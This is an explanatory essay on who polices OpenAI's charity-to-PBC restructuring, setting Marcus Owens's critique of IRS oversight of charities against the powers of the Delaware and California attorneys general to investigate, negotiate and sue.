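# Marcus Owens on who polices OpenAI's conversion: the IRS and the state attorneys general

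## Marcus Owens and the OpenAI restructuring

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity, and a charity still controls it. Between 2024 and 28 October 2025, its leaders changed its corporate form, which the press usually called a conversion. Two sets of American officials can police what happens to a charity's property during such a change: the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, and the state attorneys general, who supervise charities on the public's behalf. Marcus Owens, a Washington lawyer who once ran the IRS division responsible for charities, has argued since at least 2006 that the IRS is badly placed to do this work. If Owens is right, the job of policing OpenAI fell in practice to the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

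### Owens's career and views

Owens told a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Marcus S. Owens* (2019) that he worked in the IRS's Exempt Organizations Division from 1975 until 2000 and directed it from 1990. Exempt organizations are those that federal law excuses from income tax because of their purpose. Charities are the main kind, but the division also dealt with political groups and, after 1993, tax-exempt bonds. Its work included the excess benefit tax, a federal penalty on insiders who take more from a charity than they give in return. That tax would be the obvious federal tool if insiders bought a charity's business for less than it was worth, so Owens has run the office that would handle such a case.

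After leaving the IRS, Owens joined Caplin & Drysdale, a Washington law firm, according to his Skoll Foundation profile, *Marc Owens*. He moved to his present firm, Loeb & Loeb, in March 2015, and the firm announced the hire in *Former Head of IRS Exempt Orgs Division Marcus S. Owens* (2015). In February 2025 Loeb & Loeb described him as co-chair of its nonprofit practice. He may no longer hold that post, because the firm's website in 2026 gives his title as partner, and The Legal 500, a directory that ranks law firms, names three other lawyers as the team's leaders.

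Owens, a former IRS official, now represents foundations, charities, lobbying groups and trade associations, including in investigations by the IRS and state attorneys general, according to his biography at Loeb & Loeb. He therefore knows both enforcers at first hand, and his clients would mostly prefer less scrutiny from them. How far this colours his views is hard to tell. He complains that the IRS examines too few charities, which is not a complaint you would expect from a defence lawyer. In 2012, as Roll Call reported in *Former IRS Official Accuses ALEC of Lying About Assets* (2012), he filed two complaints with the IRS against the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative nonprofit, on behalf of a group of progressive ministers. But Owens (2013), in *Charity Oversight*, took two positions his clients would like. He proposed a new regulator on which the charitable sector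 would have minority representation, and he objected that a 2006 reform law had burdened many legitimate charities.

In his 2013 paper, Owens wrote that the agency's difficulties had in many respects not changed in nearly forty years, a period that includes his own decade in charge. That is some evidence against the possibility that he, as a former director, just thinks the agency was better in his day.

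Owens's documented views all concern charities in general, not OpenAI. In an earlier paper also titled *Charity Oversight*, Owens (2006) argued that the IRS's structure makes it poorly suited to vigorous oversight of nonprofits. In 2013 he added, almost in passing, that state attorneys general can act when they discover a violation, whereas the IRS often has to wait for an annual return. In 2019 he told Congress that the agency's ability to enforce its rules for exempt organizations had been "steadily degraded over the last decade". In February 2025, two months after OpenAI announced that it planned to end its nonprofit's control, he discussed charity enforcement with a trade reporter, Leddy, in *Can Splitting Out Exempt Orgs Save the IRS?*, but the article was about how the IRS is organized.

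Owens may well believe that only the states could police OpenAI, but that is an inference from these statements. His own proposals don't quite support it, since neither would leave the job to the states. In 2013 he proposed a new regulator, part public and part private, with better coordination between federal and state officials. In 2025 he proposed a separate enforcement agency under the IRS.

### What the law requires of a charity

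Section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code covers organizations with religious, educational, charitable, scientific and a few similar purposes. They pay no federal income tax on their charitable work, and their donors can usually deduct gifts from taxable income. ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax filings lists OpenAI's nonprofit under science and technology research. The tax exemption is federal, but a charity is normally a corporation or trust under state law, so it answers to both the federal and state governments.

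In return for these privileges, the charity's property has to stay in charity. Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, explained the reasoning in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* (2024). Taxpayers have subsidised whatever a charity owns, through the exemption and the deductions, so Jones treats the public as the real owner and the directors as trustees who look after the property. A charity can therefore never turn into an ordinary company, but it can sell its property, and Jones regards a so-called conversion as such a sale. The buyer must pay at least fair market value, the price that an informed buyer and seller would willingly agree on. The money then replaces the property and must also serve charitable purposes.

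The danger is that the same people may be on both sides of the deal. Suppose a charity owns a laboratory worth $100 million, and its directors sell it for $60 million to a company in which they hold all the shares. The directors have gained $40 million at the public's expense. Lawyers call it private inurement when a charity's earnings go to its insiders in this way. Federal law forbids it, and the insiders who profit are subject to the excess benefit tax. Samuel Handwerger, an accounting expert, called these "old, sleepy rules" in University of Maryland's Smith School of Business' *Musk-OpenAI Trial Puts Nonprofit Law in Spotlight* (2026), which is an accurate description for most charities.

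Nobody can observe the true price of something that has no market, so much depends on how the parties reach it. Jones advises directors with a financial interest to stay out of the negotiation, except as buyers, and the other directors to get expert valuations. A good price doesn't excuse a bad process, and Jones cites a case in which Delaware's supreme court found that directors had breached their duties even though the owners sold their stock at a premium. Conversely, the nonprofit lawyer Andrew Steinberg told the Associated Press that regulators will often defer to a board's judgment if none of its members stands to gain (Beaty, 2024, *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure*).

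A charity has no shareholders to object if it sells its assets too cheaply. Luís Calderón Gómez, a tax specialist at Cardozo Law School, told Fortune (2024) that American law also gives donors few ways to sue after they have made a gift. The duty to sue on the public's behalf therefore typically falls to the state attorney general. Jones, however, writes that although state law first imposed the trustees' duties, federal tax law most often enforces them. He regards a schedule to the charity's annual tax return as the IRS's main way of policing conversions. Owens's account of the agency would suggest nearly the opposite, and OpenAI is a useful case for judging which of them is closer to the truth.

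Two state attorneys general had a say in the restructuring because OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit, is incorporated in Delaware and operates in California. Delaware law governs its charter and its directors. Because it operates in California, it has registered as a charity with the attorney general there, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. California is also where OpenAI has its headquarters and most of its assets, according to the Omaha Daily Record, which noted that many conversions need only a board vote and some forms. But Kathy Jennings in Delaware and Rob Bonta in California both opened reviews of OpenAI's plans, and Bonta asked the company how it planned to move assets out of its charity, as The Markup reported in *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025).

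### Four steps from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI's founders set up the nonprofit in 2015. In a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said the founders had thought a public charity was the best vehicle for their mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. The company defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit applied to the IRS for its exemption in September 2016. Beaty found that its founding papers in Delaware gave a more modest purpose, which was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. By April 2025 the articles of incorporation included the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, which opponents of the restructuring made central to their case.

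The wording matters because a foundation can fund AI research without controlling an AI company, but it is much harder to see how it could ensure anything about AGI from outside the company that builds it.

The second step came in 2019, when OpenAI created a "capped-profit" business under the nonprofit. Investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit, according to a summary on Mondaq, a legal publishing site. The nonprofit therefore had two valuable assets, control of the business through its board and a claim on profits above the cap. That claim would be worth an enormous amount if OpenAI succeeded as its founders hoped, but nothing if it did only fairly well. The board tested its control in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then took him back.

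By the autumn of 2024 investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion and wanted the caps removed. They had leverage because OpenAI would have to return their money if the conversion failed, the Omaha Daily Record reported. In October Bret Taylor, who chaired the nonprofit's board, promised that under any restructuring the nonprofit would continue to exist and would receive "full value for its current stake", but he did not promise that it would stay in control.

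The third step was a plan that OpenAI published in a blog post on 27 December 2024. Engadget discussed the post in *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*. The business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the shareholders' interests. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025), the nonprofit would lose control of the business and concentrate on making grants.

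The word "conversion" is misleading, because no one proposed that the nonprofit itself become a company. It also makes two disputes, which need different kinds of answer, sound like one.

One question was what the nonprofit should get if it gave up its control and its claim on future profits. Beaty reported that experts could not even say with confidence which assets belonged to the nonprofit. Its tax filings were little help. By ProPublica's figures, they show total assets of $14.7 million for 2024, which can't have included anything like the market value of control over a company worth more than ten thousand times as much. The company's valuation also rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $300 billion by the following April, when the Chicago Booth Review published *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), so a price that looked fair when the talks began might have looked far too low six months later.

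The other dispute was about purpose, and no price could settle it. If the charity exists to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, then control of OpenAI is arguably what it needs for that work, and money is a poor substitute. A group of legal scholars, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees made this argument to both attorneys general in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025). They wrote that building AGI was not the charity's mission. Jones had expected in November 2024 that sound valuations and the exclusion of interested directors would greatly improve OpenAI's chances of avoiding undue legal trouble. That was a reasonable view of the price question, but it left out the question of purpose, on which the plan failed.

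On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed course and announced that the nonprofit would keep control, as O'Brien and Beaty (2025) reported in *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*. Jennings's office, the Delaware Department of Justice, later attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general in *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025). That account deserves some caution because the office is describing its own success, but the timing is consistent with it.

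OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The nonprofit was also to receive an initial stake worth roughly $130 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025). After winning concessions, neither attorney general opposed the deal. The concessions are set out in a memorandum of understanding with California and a Statement of No Objection from Delaware, and Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026) counts 20 of them.

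The charity founded in 2015 remained a charity after the restructuring, with far more wealth on paper and its legal control of the business intact. How much control it will have in practice is less certain. The Associated Press, in a report that AM 920 The Answer carried as *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, described the business as only "technically" under the nonprofit. Altman said the same day that the business's most likely path was a stock market listing.

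## What the IRS can do, and why Owens thinks it is a weak enforcer

The IRS can tax insiders who profit from a charity and revoke the charity's tax exemption, but it has no general power to approve or block a charity's deals. A charity may ask for a private ruling before a deal closes, but it doesn't have to. So the IRS could have punished a bad restructuring of OpenAI but not stopped it, and its main penalty would not have applied to most of the outside investors who stood to gain.

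### Returns and complaints

Federal oversight normally starts with Form 990, a public return that larger charities file each year. The charity must state whether it gave an insider an excess benefit, did business with its officers, or disposed of more than a quarter of its net assets. If it disposed of that much, it must also fill in a schedule listing what it gave up, the fair market value, and how it arrived at that value. Jones regards this schedule as the IRS's main way of policing conversions.

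Owens pointed out in his 2013 paper that the IRS may first read about a deal nearly two years after it happened, because a charity can file its return as late as ten and a half months after its tax year ends. Altman signed OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 on 17 November 2025, almost three weeks after the restructuring closed. The restructuring belongs on the 2025 return, which might not be due until mid-November 2026, more than a year after the event.

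The IRS also depends on the charity's own answers. OpenAI's nonprofit answered "no" to all three questions for 2024. That may well be right, since the restructuring came later, but the question about net assets is awkward for a charity whose main asset barely appears in its accounts. According to Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit could be the least of OpenAI’s problems*, Robert Weissman, president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, thought giving up control of the business should alone cost more than $30 billion. An IRS agent who read only the nonprofit's 2024 return would have seen one employee and receipts of $691,271.

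Anyone can send the IRS a complaint at any time, including before a deal closes. The IRS doesn't have to act on it, and the law bars the agency from telling the complainant what it found. Owens filed one himself against the American Legislative Exchange Council in 2012. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that follows AI companies, filed a complaint about OpenAI in July 2025, three months before the restructuring closed, and no result is publicly known.

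That silence is weak evidence of how the IRS handled the complaint, because section 6103 of the tax code keeps taxpayer information confidential. The agency may have ignored the complaint, or it may have opened an audit. Owens wrote in 2006 that the section effectively hides a charity's conduct from the public until the conduct is bad enough for the IRS to revoke the exemption.

The same rule also limits the IRS's cooperation with the states. The IRS can share information fairly freely with state tax agencies, but the officials who supervise charities usually work in other offices. Since 2006 the IRS has been able to tell those officials about a proposed revocation if they ask, or pass on possible evidence that a charity broke state law. Owens objected in 2013 that routine sharing was still illegal without some suspicion of wrongdoing. Delaware and California therefore could not count on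 seeing everything the IRS knew about OpenAI.

### Audits

In an audit, the IRS can demand documents and question the people involved, so it can learn much more than it would from the charity's annual return. But an audit usually concerns a year that is already over, and it doesn't freeze a transaction while the agents work. If a charity's political spending is flagrant, the tax code lets the IRS assess tax immediately and go to court to stop more of it, but no similar power covers the sale of a charity's business. Owens thinks prompt action should be the rule, and he proposed that charities report a violation soon after discovering it instead of waiting for the annual return.

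Few charities ever face an audit. Owens's 2013 paper gives about 8,500 examinations of exempt organizations' returns in 1970 and 3,210 in 2011, while the number of organizations more than doubled to about 1.5 million. Of the 2011 total, 2,962 were of the main annual returns. By the 2024 fiscal year the comparable figure was 666, down from 1,020 the year before, as MinistryWatch reported. The IRS also approved 113,312 applications for exemption that year and denied 74. (These figures count returns, and one organization may have several under examination, so they don't give the share of charities that the IRS audits.)

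The decline may have ended. Examinations rose 12.85% in fiscal 2025, according to Fox Rothschild's *Rhetoric Aside, Audits of Tax-Exempt Organizations Skyrocketed in FY25* (2026). But that figure includes pension plans and government bodies as well as charities, and compounding the law firm's yearly changes shows that the 2025 total is still less than half that of 2016.

The number of people the IRS has for this work is harder to establish because the government doesn't regularly publish what it spends on overseeing exempt organizations, as Owens complained in both papers. The figures he found show the division's budget rising from $61 million in 2001 to $72 million in 2004. In February 2025 the IRS was about to dismiss thousands of employees across the agency.

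The average charity's chances of an audit are a poor guide to OpenAI's, because OpenAI is perhaps the most closely watched nonprofit in the country and the IRS would need only one team to examine it. The IRS may be limited more by expertise than by staffing. Owens noted in 2013 that the most senior career officials in the federal government earned a base salary of at most about $179,700, roughly what a large law firm paid a mid-level associate. OpenAI could hire the best valuation experts available, and the IRS would have to argue against them.

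### The excess benefit tax

Until 1996, the IRS could do little to penalize a charity's insiders short of revoking the charity's exemption. Congress then created the excess benefit tax, in section 4958 of the tax code, which the insider pays rather than the charity.

Suppose a charity gives its chief executive shares worth $500 million for work worth $100 million. The excess benefit is the difference, $400 million, and the executive faces two taxes on it:

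- The first is 25% of the excess, or $100 million. The executive normally owes this even after repaying the charity, although the IRS can waive it for an honest mistake.

- The second is 200% of the excess, or $800 million. The executive owes this only after failing to repay by the legal deadline, which normally comes when the IRS formally demands or assesses the first tax.

An executive who refused to repay a $400 million gain would therefore owe $900 million in tax, so almost anyone would repay. These taxes are the only federal tool that returns assets to a charity. The tax money itself goes to the Treasury, but the threat of the second tax pushes the insider to return the excess to the charity with interest.

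The directors who approved the deal face a much smaller penalty. Their tax is 10% of the excess, which here would be $40 million, but the statute caps it at $20,000 per transaction for all of them together, or one twenty-thousandth of what the charity lost. They owe it only if they knew the deal was improper, and even then not if they had a reasonable excuse and did not act wilfully.

The tax covers people who had substantial influence over the charity at any time in the five years before the deal, their close relatives, and companies in which they hold more than 35%. It would cover a founder who sat on OpenAI's board, but a venture fund that bought shares too cheaply could keep its gain if it had no say over the nonprofit.

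Even in a case against an insider, the IRS has to win a dispute over value. Treasury regulations presume that a deal's terms were fair if directors with no stake in it approved it, relied on comparable data and recorded their reasons at the time. The IRS must then produce evidence to rebut that presumption. Jones recommended a similar process to charities planning a conversion. OpenAI's valuation was rising so fast that a careful board could have defended a wide range of prices.

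A large fortune doesn't prove an excess benefit either. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about possible conflicts of interest, citing a news report that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had disclosed a stake of nearly $30 billion. If Brockman's shares were fair pay when OpenAI granted them, their later rise in value doesn't make him owe the tax.

The letter also raised a reported proposal by Altman that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he had invested $375 million of his own money. That is closer to the kind of deal section 4958 targets, though the tax would apply only if the deal went through, OpenAI overpaid, and Altman's interest in Helion was large enough. The committee asked for a briefing and documents. It can propose new laws, but only the IRS can assess the tax.

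The IRS can usually assess the tax for three years after the charity files its return, so a transaction from October 2025 could still lead to a bill in 2029.

### Loss of exemption

Revocation is the heaviest penalty, but it penalizes the wrong parties. The charity starts to owe income tax and its donors lose their deductions, while whoever bought its property too cheaply keeps it. Revocation is broader than the excess benefit tax in one respect, because a charity can lose its exemption for substantially serving private interests of any kind, including those of outside investors, though revocation takes nothing from those investors.

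The IRS also probably couldn't have used revocation against the December 2024 plan to turn the nonprofit into a grant-maker. Federal law requires a charity to pursue some charitable purpose, and a foundation that gives money to schools and clinics does so. Whether it has abandoned the particular purpose in its charter is mainly a matter of state law. If the IRS had been the only enforcer, OpenAI could probably have ended the nonprofit's control as long as it paid enough for it.

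Control does matter to the IRS in some settings. Hetzner traces OpenAI's 2019 structure to a 1998 ruling that let nonprofit clinics team up with for-profit companies if the nonprofit kept final control. Owens ran the exempt organizations division at the time. But the ruling was about joint ventures, and a charity that just owns shares in an ordinary company doesn't have to control it.

The best argument against Owens's pessimism is that the threat of later penalties can still change a deal before it is made. Calderón Gómez told Hetzner that there weren't many ways to carry out the conversion without a large tax bill or a lawsuit from the states, the Justice Department or the IRS, and he was confident that OpenAI was paying a lot of lawyers to avoid both. Jones expected OpenAI and Microsoft to err on the generous side because an investigation would take time they couldn't spare. Jones also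 offered an innocent explanation for why the IRS had made no public challenge, which is that a charity can run a business as long as its charitable goals come first.

I find this persuasive on price.

 Fear of the IRS gave OpenAI a good reason to pay the nonprofit well, but not much reason to leave it in control.

### Owens's diagnosis

Owens blames the agency's weakness mainly on Congress's decision to give charity enforcement to a tax collector. The IRS designs its systems around collecting money. In 2006 Owens gave the example of electronic filing for charities, which the agency developed as an offshoot of its system for corporate tax returns. Guidance on charity law also competes with revenue matters for senior officials' attention. "Why is enforcement of the nonprofit area packed in with tax collecting?" he asked at a conference in February 2025, as Leddy reported. He explained that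 the theft of a small charity's entire $50,000 is trivial to a tax collector, but that fraud in charities happens in small amounts.

Owens also thinks the IRS has the wrong people for the work. Its agents train as accountants, and the system developed around applications from soup kitchens and children's sports clubs. Now the agents have to judge groups through which people express their religion or their hopes for society.

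This went badly wrong in the early 2010s, when IRS staff used terms such as "Tea Party" to pick out applications for closer review. In a 2013 radio interview, Connecticut Public's *Strict Firewall Exists Between IRS And White House*, Owens accepted that the agency was short of money but said this didn't excuse poor screening. He would have used objective signs, such as whether a group had formed within a year of an election. He predicted that employees would leave and that the scandal would undermine both audits and the review of applications. Audits did fall steeply over the next decade, though tight budgets could have caused much of the decline.

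Funding is another problem. Congress suggested in 1969 that a new tax on private foundations' investment income would pay for oversight of exempt organizations. The tax raised $720 million in 2001, nearly twelve times the division's budget that year. More recently, Owens has argued that successive IRS commissioners have had to choose between hugely expensive computer systems and the staff who enforce the law.

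Parts of this diagnosis fit OpenAI poorly. Accountants are the right people to decide whether insiders overpaid themselves, and the question doesn't involve judging anyone's religion. The sums are also large enough to matter for tax collection. Owens's points about late returns and secrecy apply much better, and because those problems come from the tax code, more funding for the IRS wouldn't fix them.

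His remedies have become more modest over time. In 2006 he wanted a new body modelled on the securities industry's self-regulator, which foundations would fund in return for a credit against their investment tax. He doubted that more IRS funding alone would make oversight much more sophisticated. His 2013 version gave government a larger role. By 2025 he was proposing to split the IRS's enforcement work between two sub-agencies, one for collecting tax and one for regulatory work such as overseeing charities, and to move the computers to a new agency elsewhere in the Treasury. His commentary appeared in *Nonprofit Policy Forum* as "Lessons from the Unintentional Fifty-Year Longitudinal Study", according to the Urban Institute's *Regulation of Nonprofits and Philanthropy Project*. The split might make regulators more attentive, but it would not by itself give them the power to halt a deal.

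### The case for leaving charities with the IRS

Many others share Owens's view of the IRS. In *The Better Part of Valour Is Discretion*, Mayer wrote that the public, scholars and Congress had criticised the agency's limited abilities in this area for decades. Mayer asked whether the IRS should change its oversight or give it up.

Philip Hackney, a law professor at the University of Pittsburgh, gives the fullest reply in *Keep Charitable Oversight in the IRS* (2024). He names Owens among the critics and agrees with them that the IRS is failing. He adds that the states are failing too, which weakens the hope that attorneys general will make up for a weak IRS. But he thinks a new regulator would make things worse. Wealthy people use charities to avoid income and estate taxes, and the IRS can't police that if it loses sight of the money that goes into them. Congress has also refused for years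 to pay for proper oversight, so a second agency would spread the same money more thinly.

The argument about lost information works against Owens's earlier proposals but is much weaker against the 2025 one, which keeps charities under the IRS. On money, Owens could answer that his 2006 plan included its own source of funds. But Congress has been able to spend the foundation tax on oversight since 1969 and has mostly spent it on other things, so Hackney's forecast seems more likely to be right.

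Hackney's solution is for Congress to remove the exemption from fields with a weak claim to it, such as hospitals and private foundations, so that the IRS has fewer organizations to watch. That could free agents for a case like OpenAI's, though they would still begin work after the deal. He also observes that state charity law is mostly about governance and stopping insiders from taking a charity's property, while federal law is mostly about the tax benefits. If so, much of the OpenAI dispute was always a matter for the states.

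### The fear of selective enforcement

Since 2025 many nonprofits have worried more about a hostile IRS than a passive one. Bloomberg Law's *Tax-Exempt Companies Ignoring Current Climate Do So at Own Peril* (2025) reported that audits hit a new low in 2024, but that government attention to exempt organizations then grew rapidly. President Trump has targeted the tax exemptions of perceived opponents. In April 2026 the Treasury previewed changes to nonprofits' reporting rules that it says will help detect fraud. Democrats and left-leaning groups fear the administration will use the changes against organizations it dislikes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nonprofits Fear Drop in Charity Work After New Trump Policy* (2026).

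Even a weak IRS can be dangerous. If it examines only a few hundred charities' returns a year, much depends on who chooses which ones, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check those choices. Federal law forbids the president to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer, but that protects charities only if officials obey it. Owens's 2025 proposal would do little to reduce the danger, since both new sub-agencies would stay under the IRS. His 2006 design was better protected, because the state attorneys general's national association would have helped appoint most of the governing body.

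OpenAI had its own reason to worry. Hetzner pointed out in November 2024 that Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its move away from its charitable origins, and that Trump, then a close ally of Musk, would soon control the federal government. If the IRS had opened an audit in early 2025 and it had become publicly known, many people would have suspected a favour to Musk, however good the legal grounds.

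## How a state attorney general can block or condition a deal

A state attorney general can ask a judge to stop a charity's deal before it closes, which the IRS can't do. But neither Rob Bonta in California nor Kathy Jennings in Delaware had the power to approve or reject OpenAI's restructuring, although press reports often describe such deals as needing an attorney general's approval. They could only threaten to sue, and attorneys general get most of their concessions from charities by using that threat to bargain.

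Under section 5914 of the California Corporations Code, a nonprofit that runs a health facility needs the attorney general's written consent before it sells a material amount of its assets to a for-profit company. Section 5916 requires at least one public meeting before the decision. If the attorney general refuses, the hospital has to go to court to challenge the decision. For most other charities, section 5911 leaves the decision to the board and any members, so the attorney general has to go to court to block a deal. Delaware's eventual "Statement of No Objection" likewise meant that the state would not challenge OpenAI's conversion, rather than that it had formally approved it.

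### Notice and documents

An attorney general first has to learn about the deal. Section 5913 of the California Corporations Code requires a nonprofit to give 20 days' written notice before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets outside the usual course of its activities. If the attorney general doesn't respond in that time, the board can go ahead. Twenty days is far too short to value a company like OpenAI, so an attorney general who learned of the deal this way would have to get more time from the charity or sue. The section may not bind OpenAI, because legislators wrote this part of the code for nonprofits incorporated in California.

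OpenAI's opponents think it has already broken this rule. In their *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), Fred Blackwell of the San Francisco Foundation and other leaders of California foundations, nonprofits and labor groups argued that OpenAI should have notified the attorney general in 2019, when it moved its staff, research and computing resources into the capped-profit business. OpenAI wrote in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that it had reported the change, but the document it cited is a registration renewal from November 2020, about twenty months after it announced the new structure. If that was the first report, the attorney general had no chance to object before the move.

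In October 2024, Delaware Attorney General Jennings wrote to OpenAI to ask that her office have the chance to review any deal "prior to its consummation", Hetzner reported.

Once attorneys general know about a deal, they can demand documents. Section 12588 of the Government Code, part of California's charity supervision act, lets the attorney general investigate a charity's transactions and order both its staff and outsiders to testify under oath and produce records. The act also covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold property in California for charitable purposes, so OpenAI's Delaware charter was probably no obstacle to an investigation.

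Jennings's authority rests more on common law, under which the attorney general represents the public as a charity's beneficiary. Robert Weissman, writing to both officials in Public Citizen's *OpenAI's For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*, cited broad investigative powers for California but, for Delaware, only the power to seek the revocation of a corporation's charter. That power still gives a charity good reason to answer the attorney general's questions.

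*Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to both attorneys general signed by former OpenAI employee Page Hedley and others, suggested 13 groups of questions. The signatories wanted OpenAI's internal estimates of the profits it might earn above the investors' caps, and asked what had changed since May 2023, when Altman told Congress that OpenAI's structure kept it focused on its long-term mission.

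### What is for sale

Suppose an attorney general now wants to know what the nonprofit should receive for giving up control. The nonprofit's tax return for 2023 showed net assets of $21 million, as Hetzner reported. Investors had just valued the business under it at $157 billion, about 7,500 times as much. Weissman suggested that the nonprofit should get 20% of the value of the business in return for control:

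0.20 × $157 billion = $31.4 billion

These figures differ so much because they measure different things.

| What the nonprofit gives up | Source of the figure | Price |
|---|---|---|
| The net assets in its accounts | 2023 tax return | $21 million |
| Control, at the October 2024 valuation | 20% of $157 billion | $31.4 billion |
| Control, at the early 2025 valuation | 20% of $300 billion | $60 billion |
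| All its assets | Bid by Elon Musk's group, February 2025 | $97.4 billion |

Weissman's 20% is a rough estimate and covers only control, but the nonprofit also had a claim on future profits. Blackwell and colleagues, relying on press reports, wrote that the nonprofit would get 2% of profits until Microsoft had received about $92 billion. Microsoft's share would be 49% for most of that time, so the nonprofit would have collected about $4 billion at most by then.

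The valuable part of the claim was the right to profits above all the investors' caps. If there is a 1% chance that those profits come to $10 trillion, and they are otherwise zero, the claim is worth $100 billion on average, before discounting for the wait. If the chance is 0.1%, it is worth $10 billion. An attorney general could defend the first assumption and OpenAI the second, with no market price to settle the disagreement.

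The attorney general has to decide what the nonprofit owns before asking an expert to value it. The petitioners asked Bonta to count the right to control OpenAI and to treat Musk's $97.4 billion bid as a minimum. OpenAI called the bid a sham and said it was irrelevant because the nonprofit was now going to keep control. It is fair to leave out the price of control if the nonprofit isn't selling it. But the nonprofit was still going to exchange its claim on profits for shares, and someone had to value both the claim and the shares.

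### Negotiation

An attorney general who finds a problem can raise it with the charity before suing. Neither state has a set procedure for these talks. The attorney general can offer not to sue if the charity changes the price, the board or the terms, which gives the charity some assurance that the deal will survive.

Delay was expensive for OpenAI, which gave the attorneys general a lot of leverage. Under the October 2024 funding round, OpenAI had two years to restructure or the investment would turn into debt, according to a news report that Blackwell and colleagues cited. A lawsuit that lasted past the deadline could hurt OpenAI even if OpenAI won.

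The same deadline weakened the nonprofit's position against its own investors. Weissman argued that the nonprofit must have agreed to the condition, and so had given away its bargaining power before talks began. He also objected that Altman would be on both sides of the negotiation, and that an outside valuer working for OpenAI would have the same conflict of interest.

Darryll Jones was much less worried about the same board. He wrote in Bloomberg Law that most of the directors were outsiders with no financial interest in the buyer, so OpenAI would not need to appoint substitutes to negotiate. Jones is probably right about what the conflict rules require. But directors with no stake in a deal can still be in a weak bargaining position, and an attorney general who never agreed to the deadline can help them here.

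### Lawsuits and remedies

If talks fail, California's attorney general can sue in state court under the supervision act and the common law of charitable trusts, which treats a charity's property as dedicated to its stated purposes. Delaware's attorney general would sue in the Court of Chancery, which hears corporate and trust cases without a jury. In the main Delaware precedent, *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the state's supreme court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", as Hedley and the other signatories noted.

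A court has several remedies to choose from:

- An injunction forbids the deal, at least until the court has heard the case. It fits best before closing, when the harm would be hard to undo. The petitioners asked for one.

- Rescission undoes a deal that has already closed and gives each side its property back. It works if the attorney general moves quickly, but becomes impractical once new investors have bought shares in the restructured company.

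- Removal of directors fits a charity that is sound except for the people running it. The signatories of the open letter wanted this for any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision.

- A transfer of assets to another charity makes sense if the purpose is still achievable but the current board can't be trusted with the property. This is what the petitioners wanted most.

- Dissolution closes the charity and sends whatever is left to others. It suits an empty shell, or a charity that has persistently abused its powers. Section 284 of Delaware's corporation law lets the attorney general ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a charter on such grounds, and Weissman wanted OpenAI's nonprofit dissolved.

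The court can also make directors pay for losses they caused.

Dissolving OpenAI's nonprofit is the harshest remedy, but it may not be the best one for the public. It would remove the one body with a legal duty to put the mission ahead of profit, unless the charity that received the nonprofit's assets also took over its control of the business.

### Why others can seldom sue

OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. If every beneficiary could sue, billions of people could challenge each board decision, so courts generally leave such suits to the attorney general. Donors can rarely sue either. A charity's own directors can, and occasionally so can someone with a special interest in the charity.

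California also lets a private person, called a relator, sue in the attorney general's name with the attorney general's permission. Musk applied for this status, and Bonta's office turned him down in April 2025. OpenAI quoted the refusal as leaving questions about its federal tax exemption to "be determined by the Internal Revenue Service". If Owens is right about the IRS, the agency might never get to those questions.

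The December 2024 plan would also have weakened the attorneys general. They can enforce the duties of a charity's directors, but Blackwell and colleagues pointed out that under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public benefit. Once the nonprofit gave up control, Bonta and Jennings would have had little say over how OpenAI developed AGI.

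### The opponents' demands and OpenAI's answer

The two groups of opponents wanted different outcomes. Blackwell and colleagues asked Bonta to sue, halt the restructuring and move the charitable assets to organizations fully independent of OpenAI. *Not for Private Gain* called for the existing nonprofit to stay in control. It compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pursue other good causes.

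Both groups relied on the rule that a charity must use its property for its stated purpose and not for other good causes. The petitioners cited *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), in which a California appeals court held that a corporation that had long operated a hospital could not use its assets to fund medical clinics. Turning an AI safety charity into a funder of health care, education and science looks like a similar and arguably bigger change.

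The petitioners also argued that OpenAI broke this rule in 2020, when it removed the aim of open-sourcing its technology from its charter. That argument could backfire, because the same amendment added the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. If property from before 2020 stays bound to the old purpose, it is hard to see how the AGI mission binds it as well.

OpenAI's lawyers answered the 9 April petition on 15 May 2025, writing that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control. That was accurate by then, because OpenAI had announced ten days earlier that the nonprofit would keep control. But eliminating that control had been OpenAI's published plan when the petitioners wrote.

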